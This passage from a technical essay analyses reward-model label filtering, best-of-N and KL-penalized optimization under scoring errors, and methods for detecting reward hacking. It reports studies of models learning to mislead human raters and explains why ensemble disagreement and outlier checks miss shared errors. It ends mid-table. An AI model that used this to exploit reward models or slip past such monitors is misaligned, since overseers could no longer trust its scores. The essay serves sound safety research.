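*TPMM-DPO* (2026) counts 169,000 pairs in the dataset, about half of the 321,600 items, so the items were probably single responses, labelled good if the rater had chosen them and bad if not. A good response would then be labelled bad whenever it lost to a better one. Suppose that raters never make mistakes, that both responses in each pair come from the same pool, and that a model measures the quality of every response exactly. If the model is given one response at a time, it will still mispredict a quarter of the labels. Cleanlab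 would flag fewer than that, because it requires some confidence, but every label it flagged would be correct.

Djuhera and colleagues also judged labels against a reward model, but they more cautiously called the pairs it contradicted potentially misaligned.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the official reward on two datasets from a simulated robot-hand task, and reports noise rates of 55% and 60%. Labels chosen by coin toss would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. The higher rates suggest that people were judging the movements by some other standard rather than labelling carelessly, so more careful raters would not remove the disagreement.

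Estimates from comparing raters with each other are lower, at least for outright contradictions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of experts and a group hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On most of the rest, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Forcing a choice turns many of those near-ties into apparent contradictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise.

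### What the assumed rate does to a filter

Under the flip-rate model from the previous section, a label is more likely wrong than right when the reward model gives it a probability below the flip rate. In terms of the margin, the condition is

margin < log(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

where ε is the flip rate. The table applies this to the rates above.

| Assumed flip rate | Label more likely wrong below a margin of | Probability of a flip at a margin of −1 |
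|---|---|---|
| 3% | −3.5 | 0.08 |
| 5% | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 0.40 |
| 39% | −0.45 | 0.63 |

At 39%, a label looks wrong if the model leans even slightly against it, so a filter that drops every label rated as probably wrong nearly requires labels to agree with the model.

The flip rate also limits how many correct labels such a filter can remove. If the reward model's probabilities are accurate and there are no real errors, the filter drops the minority's labels on a pair only when the minority's share is smaller than the flip rate. It can therefore remove at most 3% of the labels on any pair at an assumed flip rate of 3%, and up to 39% at a rate of 39%. At the higher rate, if 62% of raters prefer one response and 38% prefer the other, the filter would drop every minority label, and the remaining labels would all agree.

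Filtering can make a high estimate of label noise appear correct. The filter removes the labels that the model fails to predict, so the remaining data agree with the model much better, and the developer may conclude that the removed labels were noise.

A single error rate describes preference data poorly. Raters may almost never disagree about which of two sums is correct, yet split evenly over which of two poems is better. An average rate would be too high for the sums, so using it would discard valid labels on questions the model gets wrong. It would also treat the split over the poems as frequent rating mistakes.

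### The case for removing some disagreement

Some minority labels still don't belong in the training data, because some raters are careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who gave the same response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The response only repeated the user's prompt, so the 47 was almost certainly a mistake.

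Conflicting labels can also harm a reward model even when both sides have good reasons. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Verified data with clear guidelines substantially improved scores on every benchmark they used. This is good evidence for cleaning data, but such benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the one response that counts as better, so they would not show that it had lost a reasonable minority view.

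Liu and colleagues also kept some of the disagreement by recording what each preference was based on before using the pair. If one rater wants brevity and another wants detail, their labels no longer conflict once the data include those aims. Recording the aims helps the reward model in roughly the way a finer grid would help with the valley stations.

### Telling carelessness from a real difference

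The most direct test is to show a rater the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged responses to their own past questions, then repeated 75 of the judgements three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of them. A person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would be this consistent, so perhaps a fifth of the labels went against the rater's usual preference. The true share may be lower, because a tie the second time also counted as a change.

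Participants were more consistent when their first preference was strong. Three days later, they confirmed 74% of their judgements that one response was much better, but only 59% of those that it was slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the stronger preferences to train and test their reward model. A weak preference that the same person later reverses is poor evidence of a minority view.

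When raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, their disagreement points to real differences between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judgements of how similar two responses are. When raters judged the same pair again in reverse order, they gave exactly the same rating for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 repeats, yet ratings of meaning varied more between raters than ratings of form did. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattention, and these received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements.

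Asking raters to explain their labels helps when repeated labelling is not enough. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Weeks later, they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted it. If an item had several labels with accepted explanations, the disagreement counted as genuine variation. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or about five minutes per item, which would be hard to do for millions of preference pairs but is feasible for a sample.

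A rater's overall consistency is easier to measure, but filtering by it can change the result as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

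The new verdicts are not necessarily the correct ones, because the link between consistency and severity may be partly an artefact of the scale. A rater who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering leads to better reward models. They argue that inattention does not explain most of the inconsistency, since it persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

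Consistency tests miss constant errors, like that of the Antarctic pressure station, whose reports were wrong by the same amount every hour. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "practical", will give the same labels when comparisons are repeated, and sound reasons for them. Comparing how different groups apply the instructions, or interviewing raters, can reveal the misunderstanding. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions, because the rater's judgement was sound for the question as they understood it.

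All these tests require information that developers must collect from the start. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that public datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the label. HelpSteer2 at first gave only the average of its raters' scores. An average of 3 could have come from five raters who all gave a 3, or from two who gave a 1, two who gave a 5 and one who gave a 3. HelpSteer2 later released the individual ratings, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites as an example for others.

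## How choosing outputs by their score changes which errors matter

Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of test pairs it ranks correctly, averaged over good, mediocre and poor responses. Best-of-N sampling returns only the highest-scoring of N responses, so when N is large, nearly all its outputs come from the top of the score range. Errors in that range can determine most of the outputs even if they are too rare to affect the average.

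### Where the winning response comes from

Replace each score by its quantile u, the share of the language model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A randomly drawn response is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all N responses are below u, which for independent draws has probability u^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's quantile:

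density = N × u^(N − 1)

The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is therefore 1 − 0.99^N.

Now suppose 0.1% of responses have a defect that makes the reward model score them above all responses without it. A defective response is chosen whenever at least one of the N responses has the defect, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Winner is in the top 1% of scores | Winner has the defect |
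|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 92% | 23% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Among 10,000 randomly drawn test pairs, about 20 would contain a defective response. If the reward model got all 20 wrong, its measured accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction in which every bidder has to estimate what an item is worth. The highest bidder has usually overestimated, and the more bidders there are, the worse this gets. Their analysis uses the quantile density above, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build on it. If Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at score quantile u, the average quality of the winner is

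V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N − 1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

This formula depends only on the ranks of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. Raising N moves weight towards high values of u, which can lower the average quality only if Q falls somewhere as u increases.

V(N) can change direction more than once as N grows, contrary to a theorem that Khalaf and colleagues state for any bounded measure of true quality. Gui and colleagues prove that V changes direction no more often than Q does, but Q can do so several times. Suppose that average quality is 0.2 in the bottom half of the scores, 0.7 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.4 from there to the 99.9th, and 0.7 above that. The formula then gives an average of 0.57 at N = 4, 0.42 at N = 50 and 0.59 at N = 1,000. Stopping at the first decline is therefore sure to find the best N only when Q has a single peak.

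### Four kinds of scoring error

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues first assume that a score is the sum of true quality, which has a fixed range, and an independent error. A very high score could then come from a good response with a large error or a poor response with an even larger one. The rarer the larger error is relative to the smaller one, the more likely it is that the response is good.

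In this example, responses are equally likely to be good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0). A score of 5 requires an error of 4 if the response is good and 5 if it is bad. If errors are independent of quality, the odds that the response is good are therefore the density of errors at 4 divided by the density at 5. The table gives the resulting probability for several types of error. In the last row, errors depend on quality and are twice as large for bad responses.

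| Errors | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 if good, 2 if bad | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With Gaussian errors, the probability of an error falls by a larger factor with each additional point, so an extreme score is strong evidence of quality and more sampling keeps helping. But each further gain takes many more samples, because the highest of N Gaussian errors grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N.

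A Laplace density drops by the same factor with each point away from its peak, in either direction. Above a score of 1, a higher score adds no information and quality levels off.

Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9. An extreme score is then weak evidence of a response's quality, and as N grows, average quality falls back towards 0.5, the average for a random choice. For this row of the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11.

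In the last row, nearly all the extreme scores belong to bad responses, because only bad responses have errors large enough to produce them. Large N therefore gives worse results than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on quality, the quality of the highest-scoring response tends towards the level where errors have the widest spread, whether that level is good or bad.

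Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same result by comparing the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread, the incorrect ones catch up at roughly

N = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

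For the last row of the table, this is below 2. If the standard deviation for bad responses were 1.25 instead of 2, it would be about 3,000, so a test with a few hundred samples could miss a modest difference in spread. Yano and colleagues also show that going from one sample to two helps exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. The usual benchmarks measure roughly how often this happens, so they reflect the effect of choosing among a few samples but not among many, which depends on the tails of the score distributions.

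As N grows, even very rare heavy-tailed errors eventually determine which response scores highest. If one response in a million has an error drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest have Gaussian errors, almost all of the extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors. A curve that still rises at the largest N tested is therefore no evidence about a much larger N.

The fixed range of quality also matters, because if quality had a heavier tail than the scoring error, an extreme score would more likely come from an exceptionally good response than from an exceptionally large error.

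### The likeness to robust estimation

The first three kinds of error match the three types of influence in weather data assimilation, where an outlier's pull grows without limit, stays constant or fades. Both sets of results come from the slope of the negative logarithm of the error density, which is an observation's pull on the analysis and, for a score, measures how strongly the score favours a good response over a bad one.

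Gagnon and Desgagné (2024) explain in *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* that the Huber estimator corresponds to tails like those of a Laplace distribution, and that heavier tails further reduce an outlier's effect on the estimate. The idea that heavy tails can remove an outlier's influence on an estimate dates to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, according to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (2006), which credits Philip Dawid with establishing conditions for it in 1973.

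The faulty buoy does no harm once its observation's influence fades to zero, because the analysis then stays close to the background. But best-of-N still returns the highest-scoring response, even when the score has stopped being informative and the response's expected quality has returned to the average.

A developer could discount the scores by replacing each one with the expected quality at that score. With Gaussian errors, a score of 5 becomes 0.99 and a score of 3 becomes 0.92, so the developer still chooses the response that scored 5. With the t-distributed errors, a score of 10 becomes 0.60 and a score of 3 becomes 0.75, so the developer chooses the response that scored 3 instead. Discounting changes the choice only if expected quality falls as the score rises. To check this, the developer needs some measure of true quality for high-scoring responses.

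### Tests on simulated and real candidates

Gui and colleagues simulated several types of error with up to 512 candidates, at six levels of correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. With Gaussian errors, quality kept rising up to 512 candidates. Laplace errors never produced a clear decline. With t-distributed errors that had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, quality declined at every level of correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tails were so close to Gaussian that any decline would occur only beyond 512 candidates.

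A better reward model delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. When poor outputs had the larger errors, quality declined in four of six runs, and in one of those it fell below that of random choice. In another of the four, quality declined even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

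The next experiment used 500 problems from the MATH collection and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A language model generated 256 answers to each problem, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answer, the accuracy of its choices peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder, in the normal chat format, removed the clear decline, so the missing question alone cannot explain it. The unusual format may have contributed.

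The broadest test used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, from four language models of 2024. It covered five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and Python programming. The researchers tested thirteen reward models on each task, which gave 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the share of correct responses among the four with the highest scores to the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share in only six combinations, all of them in programming.

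In one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and 5.9 points lower at N = 32. For three others, accuracy fell with every extra sample, and at N = 32 it was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with a random choice. The evidence for the last two was weaker. The incorrect programs that scored highest tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often included documentation and explanatory text.

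The low number of failures is encouraging, but a pool of 32 is too small to show much about rare errors. At N = 32, the defect in the first table would appear in only 3% of choices. The six reward models were also poor at ranking programs in general, with accuracies between 39% and 54%, so an ordinary benchmark would have exposed them. Ranking accuracy predicted where a lower N would help on separate data about as well as the measure based on the top four did. An accurate reward model with a hidden fault at the very top has so far appeared in the simulations but not in these real pools.

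Scores alone are a poor guide to which case applies, because excellent responses and overrated ones can produce the same spread of top scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how the scores for each prompt thin out towards their maximum and uses this to set the strength of selection. Gui and colleagues could not test this method on their data, but a simpler measure of how far the top scores spread out predicted failures worse than chance.

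### Errors under penalized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty similarly concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, because its ideal result weights each response by exp(score ÷ β). If scores are quantiles and 1/β is 64, the top 1% receives 47% of the probability, the same as in best-of-64. Khalaf and colleagues show that a version of best-of-N with a random number of samples nearly matches this ideal result, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average score.

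Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out what the exponential weighting does to a reward model's errors. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting model, and that the score is a function f of true quality. They also assume that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model can then put responses in the wrong order but cannot change the overall distribution of scores. The theorem has two parts:

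1. The KL divergence depends only on β and is the same for every f.
2. The average true quality after training is ∫ f⁻¹(u) × exp(u ÷ β) du ÷ [β × (exp(1 ÷ β) − 1)], where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with score u.

Training weights each response by exp(score ÷ β). The scores have the same distribution whatever f is, so the distribution of weights is also the same, which fixes the KL divergence. The choice of f only affects which responses get the large weights. When 1/β is 64, an error at a score of 1 counts about 600 times as much as an equal error at a score of 0.9.

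The table applies the formula to four reward models at three strengths of optimization. Zhang and colleagues plot the patterns of the first three, and the fourth has the defect described at the start of this section.

| Reward model | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 64 | 1/β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 90% | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
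| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Scores the worst 0.1% highest | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Errors among ordinary responses do the most damage under weak optimization, where the second reward model gives a result below the starting model's 0.5, but they are harmless under strong optimization. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and the table supports this for large values of 1/β. The table also shows that confusing the best responses with each other does limited harm, since all of them are good, while giving a top score to a few terrible responses does much more.

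They tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. One language model writes the criteria for each prompt, and another checks responses against them. The first rubrics agreed with the judge on 66% of pairs from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as wrong. Rewriting the rubrics to distinguish between the two responses in each of four excellent pairs raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49%. On health questions, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 22% to 31%. In longer training runs, quality with the first rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while the most refined rubrics delayed the fall.

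These results fit the theorem, though not perfectly. A more diverse set of excellent responses raised the win rate further, to 34%, while accuracy on the stronger model's pairs fell to 48%. Zhang and colleagues used the same language model to propose the rubrics and judge the results, to rule out differences between the proposer's and the judge's preferences. The win rates therefore measure agreement with that model and not with people.

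*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty limits these errors only if their tail is light. Suppose that a share 1/t² of responses have an error above t, so that one in a million has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of those responses to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average score and requires a KL of only about 0.08. A trained model can get the same gain with a smaller KL by concentrating on rarer errors. One response in a trillion has an error above a million, and raising that share to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL below 0.0002. The average score can therefore become very high while the model stays close to its starting point and true quality hardly changes. If the share fell exponentially, as exp(−t), each change would require a KL of about 10.

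Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found only extremely improbable sequences. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues caution that light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors, and that real errors probably depend on quality. The second caution matters because the worst result in the table of error types came from Gaussian errors, which are light-tailed.

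An error can dominate a model's outputs without being extreme. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. Training multiplies a response's probability by an exponential factor for each of the two terms, and the spurious factor can dominate as the penalty weight β falls. Suppose that 0.1% of the starting model's responses are of a kind that the reward model scores 5 points too high, and that all responses would otherwise score equally. After ideal training, this kind makes up 13% of outputs when β is 1 and 96% when β is 0.5.

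### When a filter removes the corrections

The usual remedy for over-optimization is to collect new labels on the trained model's outputs and update the reward model. These labels often contradict the reward model, and a filter for bad labels flags such contradictions.

A reward model might score a response of the overrated kind 5 points higher than a better response. Suppose eight of ten raters notice the flaw and choose the better response, while the other two miss it and choose the overrated one. The eight correct labels then each have a margin of −5, and the two wrong labels each have a margin of 5.

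A filter with an assumed flip rate of 3% gives each correct label an 82% probability of being a flip and each wrong label a 0.02% probability. If the filter drops every label that is more likely a flip than not, it removes the eight correct labels and keeps the two from the raters who were fooled.

The table compares four ways of treating the ten labels. The pull is the sum of the labels' influences at the start of retraining, and is positive when it favours the better response. The last column is for the case where no other data affect this pair.

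| Treatment | Initial pull | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten labels | 7.9 | Better response leads by 1.4 |
| Use the loss that allows for flips | 1.4 | Better response leads by 1.5 |
| Drop probable flips | −0.01 | Overrated response leads by more and more |
| Reverse probable flips | −0.07 | Overrated response leads by more and more |

Without a filter, the new labels would have corrected the error quickly. The loss that allows for flips also corrects it, but the labels start with only about a sixth of their unfiltered pull and regain their weight as the error shrinks. For an output overrated by 8 points, they would start with about 1% of that pull, so training might end before they had corrected much of the error. Dropping the labels makes correction impossible, and the remaining data agree perfectly with the reward model.

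A lower assumed flip rate would help in this case. At 0.5%, the filter would drop only labels with margins below −5.3, so it would keep the eight labels. It would still drop them if the reward model overrated the output by 6.

ECMWF's old checks made the same kind of mistake with storm Martin. With a reward model, the mistake grows because a language model trained on the faulty scores produces the overrated kind of output more often, so there are more and more correct labels for the filter to wrongly remove.

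The error comes from the probability the filter starts with, not from its formula. The reward model gives the better response a 0.7% chance of winning, but 80% of raters choose it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a paper on scoring individual steps of reasoning, states the underlying assumption that strong disagreement between model and label is more likely to come from a bad label than from a model error once a first round of cleaning has removed most bad labels.

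This is often reasonable for randomly drawn pairs. Suppose that 0.1% of the starting model's responses are of the overrated kind and always get the highest score, that 80% of raters are not fooled by them, and that 3% of labels on all other pairs contradict the reward model by accident. Excluding close calls, the contradicting labels divide as follows.

| Pair | Contains an overrated output | Contradicting labels that are corrections |
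|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.2% | 5% |
| Best of 64 and a random response | 6% | 64% |
| Best of 1,000 and a random response | 63% | 98% |

A developer who tests a filter on random pairs would find it right 95% of the time, but on the best of 1,000 it would be wrong about almost every label it removed.

This also helps explain some evidence in favour of such filters. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label its model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the resulting labels beat the starting model more often than those trained on the original labels, so the reversals did more good than harm on average across these two datasets. That average would hardly change if a few of the reversed labels had corrected a rare, serious error. The experiment also did not test labels on outputs that a reward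 model had already selected.

Using several reward models may not help if they all learned from the same data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares filters, one of which trains eight reward models on the dataset being filtered, each with a different random seed. It averages their margins, then removes or reverses the labels with the lowest averages. Averaging reduces errors that vary with the seed, but if all eight models learned to overrate the same kind of response from the dataset, the average margin is as misleading as a single model's.

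The flip probability also doesn't show which side is wrong. The method of Cao and colleagues gave a probability of about 4% to a label that did look wrong. At its starting reliability of 0.9, the method would give about 6% to each of the eight correct labels in the example. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs other information, such as whether the response was in the data because a reward model had scored it highly.

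## Whether outlier checks can detect outputs that exploit a reward model

Weather centres find faulty observations by comparing them with a forecast. A developer could similarly look for exploits, meaning outputs that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, by checking for outputs that conflict with some reference. The choice of reference matters because a comparison cannot reveal an error that both sides share.

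### Errors that cancel

The true value drops out of an innovation:

innovation = (truth + observation error) − (truth + background error) = observation error − background error

Any error that the observation and the background share cancels out of the innovation, which is the difference between them. For example, after ECMWF's background had moved about 8 hPa towards the Antarctic station's readings, the station's 18 hPa error produced an innovation of only 10 hPa.

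Preference labels have the same weakness. If the raters and the reward model miss the same flaw, the margins are positive and an outlier check doesn't flag the comparisons.

Optimization can make such shared mistakes more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged whether a language model's answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On question answering, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward model. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People accepted more wrong answers as correct, and preliminary results suggest that on question answering they were more often completely confident when they did.

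Asking more people would not help. If five people judge independently and each has a 42.9% chance of being wrong, their majority verdict is wrong 37% of the time. At 58.5%, the majority is wrong 66% of the time. (This assumes that all questions are equally hard.)

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that a second model used as a check can overstate the quality of outputs if it was trained on the same preferences as the reward model. They used a large evaluator to judge language models trained against smaller reward models. The evaluator was more accurate than the best of the smaller reward models on ordinary pairs of summaries (79.5% against 71.4%), but it had the same training data. A different language model that had not seen those data found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

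### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines, usually by averaging. If the models disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement seems a natural warning sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what it can and cannot reveal. In the simplest case, each of J models gives a score equal to

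true quality + shared error + the model's own error

with the parts independent of one another. Then

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance ÷ J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) ÷ J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error does not appear in the second formula. Suppose five reward models all score a response 8. Its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with all five models overrating it by 3, and no calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart.

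Disagreement can also give false alarms. If the models' errors are large but unrelated, their scores scatter widely while the average stays fairly accurate.

In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. If all four have the same error variance, about 56% of that variance is shared. Averaging their scores then removes a third of the variance, and their disagreement reflects only that third. The other two thirds stays in the average and does not affect how much the judges disagree. The shared part may be smaller, because the study measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the four.

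Best-of-N sampling then selects for the error that remains. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have light tails, the selected response is overrated on average by at most √(2 × v × ln N), apart from any constant offset for the prompt, where v is the variance of the combined score's error. With 32 samples and an error variance of 1 per judge, this limit is 2.6 for a single judge, 2.1 for the four judges in the example and 1.3 for four independent judges.

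An ensemble is still better than a single judge. On school-level mathematics problems with 32 candidates each, averaging five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the typical single judge and reduced overrating. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the judges gave no clear further gain. The language model solved only 3% of the problems it attempted, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

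Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

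Some of these items divided the human annotators, so not every disagreement with the majority was a mistake. But the result was similar on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, where the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. At the correlation in the main test, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

Neither test tracked disagreement while a language model was learning to exploit an ensemble. Older evidence is mixed. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found only a weak relation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its errors, according to Afrin and Shihab. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more about a language model's outputs as training went on, especially if the reward models had different pretraining. But they also found five exploits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In one, the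 language model learned to format its responses as lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's responses after training against the ensemble. In another, summaries doubled in length.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same way. Near the boundary between good and bad responses, small differences in training lead them to score the same response differently. Far from the training data, the models may all apply the same rough rule, such as "lists are better", and so give similar scores.

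A more recent experiment gives some support to using disagreement between reward models as a check. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three versions of a language model with different limits on how far each could move from its starting point, then optimized each against an ensemble of three reward models. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and the measure of exploitation rose in the same order, from 31 to 43 to 146. The more exploitation a run showed, the closer its outputs were to the reward models' training data, so a check based on distance from those data would have ranked the three runs in reverse.

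This is weak evidence, because three runs would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The measure of exploitation is also doubtful. It divides the reward-model score and true performance by their respective starting values, then subtracts the second result from the first. The difference was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that the score lagged behind true performance, the opposite of exploitation. The totals included only the positive stretches.

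### Outliers in a compressed representation

The strongest evidence that exploits can stand out comes from a method that does not compare estimates of quality at all. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compare a language model's outputs with those it produced before reinforcement learning. Their reward model, InfoRM, first reduces each response to 128 or 256 numbers and then calculates the score from these. Training rewards the numbers for predicting raters' choices and penalizes them for carrying other information:

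objective = average log-probability of the labels − β × KL(compressed representation ‖ standard Gaussian)

A larger β forces stronger compression, which is meant to keep what raters care about and discard features that merely correlate with it.

The outlier check has four steps:

1. Collect responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, compress them with InfoRM, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the results.
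2. Compress each response s from the trained model and calculate its squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Calculate the probability that an ordinary response would be at least this far away. If the original responses are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per number.
4. Call the response an outlier if this probability is below 0.01, and report the share of outliers.

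For uncorrelated features, D² is the sum of the squares of each feature's deviation, measured in standard deviations. The test is therefore a background check on many quantities at once, with the old model's outputs as the background. If training changed nothing, the test would still flag about 1% of responses as outliers.

Combining so many features can hide a large change in one of them. With 128 features, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses and the cut-off is about 168. A response that is typical in 127 features would reach the cut-off only if it were about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one.

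The false-alarm rate of 1% is also approximate. Miao and colleagues keep only samples within a high-probability region to make the reference data look more Gaussian. Removing the tails, as ECMWF's old checks did with radiosonde temperatures, can make the estimated spread too small, which increases the number of ordinary responses that count as outliers.

In every combination of 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploits lay much further from the original outputs than other responses did, and they formed a separate group in plots. During training against a standard reward model, the outlier rate was low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training when the rate rose gave better results than the usual KL penalty did.

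Detection depended on both the features and the distance measure. In a standard reward model's internal representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. Even in InfoRM's representation, exploits overlapped heavily with other outputs under straight-line distance, because that measure ignores how much each feature normally varies.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives some independent support for the general idea. It reports that the language model's internal activity differed more between exploiting and normal responses than among responses within either group.

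### What GPT-4 counted as an exploit

InfoRM's results depend on GPT-4's ability to recognize exploits. GPT-4 was instructed to look for three signs: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. All three are easy to notice, so a test limited to them favours an outlier check. A fluent, relevant answer with a convincing mistake would not count as an exploit, even though people in the 2024 study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The results also omit any exploits that GPT-4 fails to recognize.

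InfoRM learns its features from preference labels, so its outlier check can also miss problems that raters overlook. If raters never check whether cited sources exist, that information does little to predict their choices, and training favors removing it from the features. A language model could then begin to invent sources without moving far from its original outputs in the compressed representation. A mistake shared by all the raters does not cancel here as it would in a margin, but it can still determine which changes the detector measures.

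### Penalizing distance during training

Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward, so that training discourages outliers. The table compares language models trained with InfoRM and this penalty to those trained with InfoRM alone, with GPT-4 as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | Wins on helpfulness prompts | Losses | Wins on harmlessness prompts | Losses |
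|---|---|---|---|---|
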